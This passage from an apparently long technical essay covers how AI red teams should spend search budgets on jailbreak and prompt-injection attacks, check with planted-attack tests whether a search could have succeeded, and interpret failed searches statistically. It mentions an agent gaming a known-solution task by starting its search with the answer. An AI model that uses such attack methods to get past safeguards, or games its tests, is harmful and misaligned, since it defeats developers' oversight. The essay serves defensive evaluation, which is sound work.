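In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a schedule for testers who know nothing about the curve. The runs have lengths

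$$1,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,4,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,4,\,8,\,\dots$$

in whatever unit the tester chooses. Each time the schedule completes a pair of runs of the same length, it follows them with one run twice as long. It therefore spends similar amounts of effort on short, medium and long runs. If the best fixed length needs $T$ steps on average, this schedule needs at most a constant times $T\log T$. As Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) explain in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe*, no schedule that works for every curve can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

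The guarantee is about the time until success, but a red team may exhaust its budget first. If the unit is 50 steps and an attack takes 400 steps to find, the first run long enough to find it is the fifteenth, which ends 1,600 steps into the campaign. A tester with 500 steps would run out before starting that run. Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths in practice.

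The Luby schedule did better in a search that resembles using language models to write attacks. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write and revise programs to control a steel-rolling mill, with a simulator scoring each attempt. They made 52 separate runs and used the records to simulate different schedules. With a unit of five attempts, the Luby schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many attempts as runs of the best fixed length, which was between 12 and 24 attempts depending on the target score. With a unit of one attempt, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because most of the budget went to runs too short to be useful.

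Their results also show why a tester should compare whole runs, not just the next attempt. Until about the fourth attempt, restarting gave a better next attempt than continuing did. But runs of 10 to 20 attempts gave the best results overall, because later revisions built on earlier ones.

### Dropping weak runs early

A tester can start many runs, pause them, and continue only the promising ones, instead of fixing every run's length in advance. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analyse successive halving, a simple way to do this. It splits the budget equally between rounds, divides each round's share equally among the runs that remain, and drops the worse half after each round.

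With 500 steps and eight starts, successive halving has three rounds. All eight runs get 20 steps, the best four get 41 more, and the best two get another 83. This uses 490 steps and takes two runs to step 144. The table compares it with other ways of dividing 500 steps. In each of the table's three cases, one start in ten succeeds, but only once it reaches the step shown. For successive halving, the lower figure assumes that early scores are no better than random, and the higher figure assumes that they always rank good starts above the rest.

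| How to spend 500 steps | Success at step 50 | Success at step 140 | Success at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three runs of 166 | 27% | 27% | 0% |
| Ten runs of 50 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| One run of 400, two of 50 | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| Luby schedule, unit of 50 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Successive halving, eight starts | 34–57% | 19–57% | 0% |

Successive halving is the best choice in the middle column if early scores predict final scores well, and worse than three equal runs if they don't. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that it picks the best run if the budget is large enough. The budget needed depends on how quickly the runs settle into their final ranking, which nobody knows in advance, and a run with low early scores could still turn out to be the best.

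In suffix search, dropping runs with high loss could discard the ones that would have succeeded, because Liao and Sun found that the suffix with the lowest loss often fails when others work. A tester can use old records to check how often the runs that eventually succeeded were in the lower-loss half at step 20.

### Breadth against depth in practice

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) applied these ideas to suffix attacks. It compared the standard search with a version that spread the same 500 steps over several starts, which raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%.

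The study also changed how the search selected candidates, so breadth alone doesn't explain this gain. Two intermediate versions, which used several starts but only part of the new selection rule, reached 55.0% and 65.2%. Selection therefore accounts for a large part of the difference between 55.0% and 78.7%. With another base method, one of the intermediate versions scored 62.8%, slightly below the original single run's 64.3%. Xiao and colleagues did not test several starts with the old selection rule throughout.

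One experiment varied the number of starts while keeping the total at 500 steps. Using several starts generally produced suffixes that worked better on other models than using one, but success didn't rise steadily with the number of starts. This comparison still mixes the effect of more starts with the effect of selection, because a selection rule has less to choose from when there is only one start.

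We also can't put 43.7% into the formula for repeated runs, because each percentage is the share of 200 test requests for which one final suffix worked, not a point on a run-time distribution. Xiao and colleagues report less than half the search time for the same number of steps, which suggests that the steps may not have used the same amount of compute. The models are also old, and include Llama 2, from 2023, and the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result is a good reason to test several starts on a current model, but we can't use it to predict how much they would help.

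Studies of other searches by language models haven't found a single best split either. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made 40 runs of 200 attempts for each of three methods on five programming and mathematics tasks. They then used the records to estimate how well every combination of run length and number of runs would have done. On one scheduling task, with a budget of about 800 attempts and the same language model writing the programs, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 attempts and another with 36 runs of 22. On a different task, the method that ranked last with one run was the best with 40 runs.

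*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, gives more weight to long runs. It reports that the frequency of improvements fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts so far. If that pattern holds, attempts 50 to 500 would bring about as many improvements as attempts 5 to 50, so a long run with few recent improvements may still improve if it continues.

More runs also give a search more chances to exploit a faulty judge. In Oved and colleagues' study, 2 of one method's 40 runs scored extremely well by scheduling only one of 100 transactions. A red team that makes many more runs should check the successes with a better judge.

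### Restarts share blind spots

A restart usually changes only the starting point and the random choices. If the score ranks failed attacks above successful ones, every run still follows that score. No run will find an attack that needs a kind of step the method never takes.

Suppose a method has a 10% chance of success per run on half of a set of requests, and no chance on the other half. Ten runs per request would succeed on about 33% of the requests. A thousand runs per request would succeed on 50%, and further runs would add almost nothing. Because of this ceiling, a failed campaign is limited evidence that a model is robust.

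Attackers that write in ordinary language may be especially prone to this. *Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) reports that the first candidate in such a search strongly shapes later ones. To reduce this bias, the method also had the language model write its own first candidate. That may not be enough, because a model can return to the same few ideas from many starting points. In Siboni and colleagues' study, separate runs tended to converge on textbook steelmaking methods, and only one of the 52 runs found the best program.

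The first check is to compare where runs end. If 50 runs end in 50 different places, there are probably more than 400 possible endings, because with fewer, the chance of at least one repeat would be above 95%. But 50 different texts can share one idea, as the claims of authority in Climbing the Hill did. So when attackers write in ordinary language, testers should compare techniques as well as texts.

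The second check is to plot the number of different successful attacks against the number of runs. If a campaign has no successes, the plot can count the techniques that appear in the final candidates instead. The order of the runs is arbitrary, so it helps to average the curve over many random orders. If the curve is still rising, more runs of the same kind will probably find something new. If it has flattened, the tester should make a few runs from a different source of starting points. Suppose 20 runs produced nine techniques, only one of them new in the last ten runs. Ten runs from another source then produced five new ones. The first curve had flattened because of where the runs started, and more runs from the same source would have been a poor use of the budget.

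Neither check can reveal attacks that the method misses from every starting point. Finding them requires a different attack method. Rival methods, for example, succeeded with the three techniques that AutoPI's broadest strategy had missed.

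## Checking that the attack could have succeeded

Red teams can check an attack method with a known-solution test, in which they run the method on a case where they know an attack exists. If the method finds none, its failure to find attacks in other cases means very little. Medical laboratories can similarly check a negative blood test by running the same method on a sample that does contain the infection.

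Repeating this on many cases gives an estimate of the detection probability, the chance that a campaign finds an attack if one exists in the stated space. Without such an estimate, it is unclear whether a null result came from a robust model or from a search that would have missed an existing attack.

### Planting attacks in image classifiers

The method comes from research on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker changes a picture's pixels slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the program puts it in the wrong category. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against this, but only a handful have held up. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to spot weak evaluations before anyone broke the defence.

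Zimmermann and colleagues alter the classifier so that a successful attack must exist. Most of a classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns the features into a category. The researchers keep the feature layers but train a new last layer for each picture. They make many slightly changed copies of the picture, some well inside the limit on changes and some exactly at it, and train the new layer to answer 0 for the inner copies and 1 for the copies at the limit. If the new layer gets every copy right, every copy at the limit is a successful attack, because it changes the answer without exceeding the limit. If it makes mistakes, they skip that picture.

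They then run the defence's original attack on the altered classifier and record how often it finds an input that produces a 1. For comparison, they try random inputs, using about as many queries as the attack did. If random inputs do nearly as well, the test is too easy to show anything.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test, which had a pass mark of 95%. In one evaluation, the attack found a solution for only 4% of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a programming mistake that let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed the mistake and allowed more steps, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

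Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious pictures, but its evaluation had used an attack that ignored the detector. Such an attack could pass the test by luck if the detector rarely reacted to the planted solutions. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted version, in which the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 26% on the normal version and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

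The test made mistakes in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed. One used a sound attack with the wrong labels, which the test couldn't detect because the altered classifier's predicted labels are always the true ones. In the other, random inputs succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. They compare a failed test to a gap in a proof, where the theorem may still be true but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

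### Brute force on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2023. They found solutions by brute force, then checked whether attack methods could find them too. They tested GPT-2, which was already old and small, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute.

To build a test case, Carlini and colleagues placed up to a million different token strings in front of a piece of Wikipedia text and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next each time. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", whatever came earlier. But if the preceding text is "The first name [", it will probably close the bracket instead. They chose a rare output of this kind as the target, with a prevalence of $10^{-6}$, meaning that about one string in a million would produce it. The attack method then had to find any string of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending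 on the case, that produced the target.

They tested two leading methods. ARCA improves a string one token at a time. GBDA uses gradients to adjust the probability of each token at each position, then draws strings from those probabilities. The table shows each method's pass rate, averaged over eight sets of cases, and the results when the methods could use more tokens than the original solution had.

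| Tokens the method could use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the original solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the test contains only cases that it had already solved. A fresh search of a million random strings would succeed about 63% of the time at this prevalence. Searching 256,000 random strings, the standard budget of the later suffix search, would succeed about 23% of the time, twice as often as ARCA did. However, a fair comparison would need equal budgets.

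The methods failed even though solutions existed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a prevalence of one in a million means about 2,500 working two-token strings and $10^{41}$ working ten-token strings.

The test shows that ARCA can miss attacks that exist. Its failure on the safety-trained model Vicuna therefore didn't prove that Vicuna was robust, which is what Carlini and colleagues wanted to find out. But 11.1% is not the share of real attacks that ARCA finds. On GPT-2 itself, ARCA made the model produce chosen toxic words 67% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question, and 84% when they came after. The test cases were therefore probably harder than the real task on the same model, partly because ARCA had 30 tokens in the toxicity experiment.

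### A model that must not write "purple"

The results of these tests are hard to judge because people disagree about which replies are harmful. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this difficulty by calling a reply unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". They trained three small open models to avoid the word. On 285 questions that invited it, such as what colour red and blue make, the best version of each model avoided it every time. When they added strings found by the standard suffix search, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

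Kim and colleagues then trained the models further on ten of these strings and tested them on ten new ones, which the search had found using the models before the extra training. The models resisted every time. But when Kim and colleagues ran the search again on the newly trained models, the models' success rates at avoiding the word fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

On one model, the search needed 500 steps before the extra training and 2,300 after it. A red team that kept to its old budget could easily have reported a null result. On another model, the search failed until Kim and colleagues changed how it formatted its prompts.

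They also tested three defences that act on the prompt before the model answers, each on all three models. In seven of the nine combinations, the defended model resisted the standard attack at least 99.6% of the time. Attacks that took the defence into account lowered this rate to between 0% and 37.5%.

A filter that blocks every reply containing "purple" can't fail on this problem, so it is useful as a negative control, a case where no attack exists. If a campaign reports a success against the filter, something is wrong with the judge or the set-up.

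The figures from these three studies are out of date, because the models are old and few people would choose ARCA or GBDA for a serious campaign today. But a red team can still run the same kinds of test on a current model with a current attack method.

### Planted triggers

A tester can also plant an attack in a language model by training it to produce a particular output whenever it sees a secret trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

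Maloyan and colleagues rated several methods from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's output matched the target. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the 2023 suffix search, scored 0.068 when run from its public code. The winning team's version scored 0.987, and most contestants came close to 1. A red team that ran the public code and found nothing would have learned mainly that it needed a better implementation of the attack.

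The winners recovered hardly any of the planted triggers, though. Their strings scored 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, which is within the range of 0.14 to 0.17 for random sentences of a similar kind. The search had found other inputs that produced the same outputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same gap and questions whether such methods can be used for reliable auditing.

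How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a red team wants to know whether anyone can make the model produce a certain output, any input that produces that output should count as a detection. If the team wants to know what trigger a saboteur planted, the winning method, which scored 0.987, was almost useless.

### Stronger attackers in 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences also includes a known-solution test that did not require planting a solution. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence, the participants and an automated search attacked the same target.

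At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, so an attack existed in all of them. The search found one in 20 scenarios (69%) within 800 queries, so its null results in the other nine were misleading. The 95% confidence interval for the search's detection rate runs from about 49% to 85%. This interval is too narrow because the scenarios reuse a few models and defences and so aren't independent.

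The comparison puts the search at a disadvantage, because it ran once per scenario while up to 500 people tried. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think the search would benefit a lot from several independent runs, because its results varied greatly from run to run. The 69% is the success rate for one run per scenario, so a campaign with restarts would probably do better.

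Their results for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a weak attack can be. A fixed, prewritten attack had a 0% success rate against the model, both without any added defence and with each of seven defences. The adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time in the same set-ups.

*Claudini*, from 2026, shows how quickly new attack methods can outperform a good one. AI agents wrote new methods for attacking GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. With the same computing budget for each attack, the best existing method succeeded against this model on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, and the best agent-written method succeeded on 80%.

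These percentages correspond to 19 and 32 of the 40 requests. Attacks therefore existed for at least 32 requests, and the older method missed at least 13. It found attacks for at most 59% of the requests that had one (19 of 32). The true rate could be lower, because some of its 19 successes may have been on requests where the other method failed, and attacks may exist for requests on which both failed.

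The 80% is probably slightly too high, because the study made two runs of 100 versions each and reported the version from each run that did best on these same 40 requests. But the best version from the other run reached 75%, so the improvement is unlikely to be just luck.

A detection rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and attack method, including the method's settings and budget. Nasr and colleagues tried the same search on two models protected by the same defence, Spotlighting, which marks the text that a model should trust. The search succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. These aren't detection rates, because we can't tell how many of the failures on GPT-5 Mini were cases where a working attack existed and the search missed it. But a tester who measured the search on Gemini and assumed that it would work as well on GPT-5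 Mini could be badly wrong.

### Running the test

A red team can run its own known-solution test as follows.

1. Choose cases with known attacks. The best are requests to the real target, or to a close relative of it, on which a person or a different attack method has already succeeded. Remove the known attack and make the campaign find its own, as OpenAI did when it reused scenarios from a human red-teaming competition to test GPT-Red. If there are too few such cases, use a less protected version of the model, or train a copy of it to misbehave in a planted way. *AuditBench* (2026) is a recent example, with models that have hidden behaviours and training that teaches them not to reveal these. Replay every known attack several times and check that the campaign's judge accepts it.

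2. Match the difficulty as closely as possible. Give the test model the same defences as the real target. Draw random prompts to estimate how common attacks are in each case, and compare correlation lengths and flat steps with those measured on the real target. Nobody knows how rare attacks on the real target are, so prepare cases at several levels, for instance with one attack per 1,000, per 100,000 and per million prompts. The rarest level may be affordable only on a small model.

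3. Run the identical campaign. Keep the code, the budget, the number of restarts, the stopping rule and the judge the same. Do any tuning on separate cases. One person should keep the known attacks, and the people running the campaign should preferably not know which targets are tests.

4. Add two comparisons. Run a random search with the same number of queries, to see whether the attack method adds anything. Also run the campaign on a target that can't fail, such as a model behind an exact output filter, to catch false alarms.

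5. Count every input that works as a detection, even if it looks nothing like the known attack. For each level of difficulty, record the number of cases, the number of detections and the confidence interval.

6. Repeat the test when the model, its defences or the attack method changes.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the campaign's detection rate. If the campaign finds attacks in 18 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for that rate is about 68% to 99%. If it finds all 20, the lower bound is still only 83%. If it finds 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 82% to 95%. These intervals assume independent cases, so 20 triggers planted in one model by the same procedure may provide less information than 20 cases from different models.

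The test runs need the same budget as the full campaign because some searches make no visible progress for a long time. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against one defence, and its scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. A team that stopped its test runs early to save money would underestimate what the full campaign can do, and giving them extra time would lead it to overestimate.

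Zimmermann and colleagues instead recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search does much worse. This is a sensible way to catch broken code, but it can't estimate a detection rate, because the tester has picked the difficulty at which the rate is high.

A campaign can have a good chance of finding an attack even if its success rate per case is low. Suppose that attacks exist for ten of the requests in a campaign, and that the method has an 11.1% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The campaign would then have a 69% chance of finding at least one attack. If an attack existed for only one request, the chance would be 11.1%. A team should therefore decide whether it wants to detect a model that fails on many requests or a single weak point, and report the chance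 of detecting that.

### Are the test cases too easy or too hard?

The main objection to known-solution tests is that the planted attacks may not resemble the attacks that matter. A campaign that finds 90% of planted attacks may find a much smaller share of natural ones, or a larger share.

There is good evidence that planted cases can be too easy. In the 2023 competition, one team found that a known trigger for one target was an excellent starting point for finding a trigger for another, even if the triggers and targets had nothing in common. The planting process had apparently linked them in a way that natural attacks may not be. Maloyan and colleagues add that a competent saboteur would withhold much of what the contestants were given, including the list of harmful outputs.

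A search can also exploit an artificial feature of the test. The agents in *Claudini* developed some of their methods on a known-solution task, in which a 15-token input had to make a model produce ten random tokens. A solution should exist, because the input can ask the model to repeat the ten tokens. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could start the search with the answer already in the input. This version had a lower loss on unseen targets than any other agent's best version. However, when the researchers used it for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks, it did worse than the best existing method after tuning.

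In the same experiment, the best methods without the shortcut succeeded on all 50 prompt-injection tests against that model, compared with 82% for the tuned existing method. The agents had developed them on random tokens and on other models, so results on an artificial task can carry over to a real one. To guard against shortcuts, a team should read some of the solutions and check that the method would work the same way on the real target.

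Cases can also be too easy because any competent attacker solves them. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easier ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. On the easier scenarios alone, the two would have scored about the same.

Other tests are too hard. ARCA did much better at getting GPT-2 to produce toxic words than at solving the brute-force cases, and four of the improved attacks on image classifiers broke the real defence but failed against the altered one. A poor score on a very hard test is therefore weak evidence that a campaign would miss ordinary attacks.

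Natural cases avoid the artificiality of planting, but they include only attacks that someone has found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. The search's 69% in Nasr and colleagues' scenarios may therefore be too optimistic for a target that hundreds of people have failed to break.

Earlier versions of a model can supply natural cases, but training can make them a poor match for the current version. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and in one set of scenarios it succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. The earlier successes show that GPT-Red is a capable attacker. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which may have protected it mainly against the kinds of attack that GPT-Red tends to find. Similarly, in the "purple" experiment, extra training stopped every new string from the old search but almost none from a search on the retrained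 model. A team in this position should also test the model with an attacker whose attacks were not used in the training.

The test is still useful because easy and hard cases serve different purposes. A campaign that fails on cases clearly easier than the real target is too weak, and the team should fix it before drawing any conclusion from a null result. A null result deserves much more weight if the campaign succeeds on cases at least as hard as the attacks the team worries about.

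The best solution is to report the detection rate at each level of difficulty, much as a chemist reports the smallest amount of a substance that a test can detect. Suppose a campaign finds attacks in 19 of 20 test cases where one prompt in 10,000 works, in 12 of 20 where one in a million works, and in 1 of 20 where only a single secret string works. If the campaign then finds nothing on the real target, the team can say, without knowing how rare the real attacks are, that it would probably have found attacks of the most common kind, might well have missed the rarer ones, and had little chance of finding a secret string.

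Rarity is only one part of difficulty, so even this report is incomplete. Two cases may have the same number of solutions, but the score may lead towards them in one case and away from them in the other. The cases at each level should therefore call for different attack techniques. If a campaign finds every planted attack that relies on a false claim of authority but none that relies on switching languages, an average detection rate of 50% would hide that difference.

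## How much a failed search should change belief

A red team that finds no attack should become less confident that one exists. By Bayes' rule, the size of the change depends on the prior probability $p$ that an attack exists in the stated space and on the detection probability $d$, which known-solution tests can estimate.

A null result can come about in two ways. Either an attack exists and the campaign misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or no attack exists, which has probability $1-p$. The probability that an attack exists after a null result is therefore

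$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

A null result multiplies the odds that an attack exists by $1-d$. A prior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If $d$ is 0.111, ARCA's pass rate on the GPT-2 test cases, the odds fall to 8 to 1 and the probability to 0.89. If $d$ is 0.95, the odds fall to 0.45 to 1 and the probability to 0.31.

| Prior | $d=0.111$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.95$ | $d=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
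| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A prior of 0.99 that a working attack exists is reasonable for a space as large as all 20-token suffixes, where even a tiny share of the strings is an enormous number. No realistic campaign can lower that prior much by failing. A team will usually learn more by asking whether a particular kind of attacker, with stated access and resources, could find an attack.

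The prior can also differ between kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A failed search on the biological requests would be poor evidence about the other requests.

If the attack method misses 30% of vulnerable cases no matter how often it is restarted, $d$ can't exceed 0.7, and a failed search can lower a prior probability of 0.9 only to 0.73. Adding a different method that reaches half of the missed cases would raise the maximum $d$ to 0.85, and a failed search could then lower the probability to 0.57.

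### When the detection probability is uncertain

If a campaign found 18 of 20 known attacks, setting $d$ to 90% in the formula lowers a prior of 0.9 to 0.47. But the 95% interval for $d$ runs from 68% to 99%, and those endpoints give posteriors of 0.74 and about 0.1.

For a single null result, the correct value of $d$ is the average over its plausible values. If the team considered every value equally plausible before the test, that average is $19/22$, or 86%, and the probability after the null result is 0.55.

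Uncertainty about $d$ matters more when a team repeats the campaign. A team that has not tested its code might give equal chances to the code working, with $d$ at 0.95, and to a bug making $d$ zero. One null result would then lower a prior of 0.9 to 0.83. A second would lower it only to 0.82, because the first has already made the bug much more likely. A known-solution test would be a better use of the money than a third campaign.

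### Judge errors lower the detection probability

A campaign detects an attack only if the search finds it and the judge recognises it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies. The table shows how each judge would affect the results of a search that finds 95% of attacks, assuming the search produces one successful reply and the prior is 0.9.

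| Judge | Harmful replies it caught | Resulting $d$ | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

With the weakest judge, even a very good search would provide almost no evidence if it failed. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current model would probably do better. A judge would also be more likely to catch a success if the search produced more of them. With ten successful replies, the 7B model would catch at least one 85% of the time if it judged each independently, but a judge that misses one reply may well miss others like it.

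The HarmBench classifier's 97% figure may overstate its performance, because Gao tested it on the validation set its developers built for it. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the same classifier missed nearly half of the successful attacks. A team therefore needs to measure the miss rate on replies like those its own campaign produces.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that automated judges do little better than chance on replies produced under attack. Another automated judge had flagged all 6,642 of the replies that people labelled, and the labellers considered 78% harmless. This is good evidence of false alarms, but it can't show how many successful attacks that judge missed, which is what matters for a null result.

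Reading a random sample of the "safe" replies helps less than one might expect. If reviewers read 300 of 100,000 replies and find no missed attack, up to 1,000 replies (1%) could still be successful attacks. Starting with the highest-scoring replies is better.

Teams should avoid counting judge errors twice. If the known-solution test used the campaign's own judge, the measured detection rate already accounts for the judge's misses. If the team first discarded every case whose known attack the judge rejected, the rate excludes those misses.

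### No attacks, or only rare ones

Existence is a yes-or-no question, while a developer often wants to know how frequently a model fails. For that, a tester can draw $n$ independent prompts from a stated source. If a share $h$ of prompts from that source cause a failure, the chance of seeing none is $(1-h)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. For 520 prompts with no failures, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

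The rule can support a claim that the failure rate is low, but never that it is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.5%, at which 1,000 trials still produce no failures 0.67% of the time. A low rate may also offer little protection. At 0.57%, an attacker who tries 1,000 prompts from the same source has a 99.7% chance of at least one success.

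A judge that misses attacks loosens the bound. If it catches 65% of successes, zero detections in 520 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.89% on the true rate, and the bound rises to 3.3% if it catches only 17%. These figures treat the judge's miss rate as known. *Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) derives a correction for testers who must estimate the miss rate from a small set of human labels, and finds that they lose significant statistical power.

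FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four leading models show how much uncertainty can remain after a search finds nothing. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining 67 known techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random nor the expert combinations included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

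The successes against Grok and Gemini show that the test can detect weaknesses, but not that it would have detected one in the other two models. If the random combinations were drawn uniformly, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws puts an upper bound of 0.3% on their share of the search space. The space holds over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain. The space also excludes every attack that adapts to the model's replies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the result "is not a certificate of safety".

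### What a clean benchmark can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a riskier one. The answer is a likelihood ratio, the chance of the result with the riskier model divided by its chance with the safer one. For harm rates $h_1$ and $h_0$, with $h_1$ the higher, it is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-h_1}{1-h_0}\right)^n.$$

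Multiplying the prior odds by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds that the model is the riskier one. If $\Lambda$ is near 1, the result provides almost no evidence.

Kaur mostly compares a harm rate with one half as high. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on that many prompts gives $\Lambda=0.07$, which cuts the odds that the model has the higher rate about fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda$ is 0.77, which turns even odds into a 44% chance that the model has the higher rate.

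The number of prompts needed rises in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of this rate against half of it | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

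Seven of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. Those seven are big enough to catch a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts but too small to catch one that occurs once in 1,000. A benchmark limited to 100,000 prompts could not halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

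How much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the developer should release it only after evidence that cuts the odds of it being unsafe a hundredfold. That takes 915 failed prompts for the most common harm in the table and 92,097 for the rarest.

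Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure for harm rates above about 1 in 750. A model with a 1% harm rate, for example, should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a single failure would suggest a lower rate. This comparison applies only to how often a model fails. One reproducible successful attack is enough to show that an attack exists.

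### Discrimination matters more than attack success

The same formula works for an adaptive campaign. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a risky model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A null result multiplies the odds that the model is risky by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If "safe" means that no attack exists, and if the judge raises no false alarms, then $q_0$ is zero, $q_1$ is $d$, and the factor is the $1-d$ from the posterior formula.

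Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of safe ones. One null result then cuts the odds that a model is risky by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a null result provides no evidence about whether the model is risky.

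A campaign can easily have a high success rate against safe models if the judge counts trivial violations. If it gets almost any model to write something mildly rude, its attack success rate will be high, but its failures will be little evidence of which models would help someone build a weapon. Measuring $q_0$ is difficult because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. When $q_0$ can't be measured, Kaur recommends using an upper limit on it, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

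### What counts as one trial

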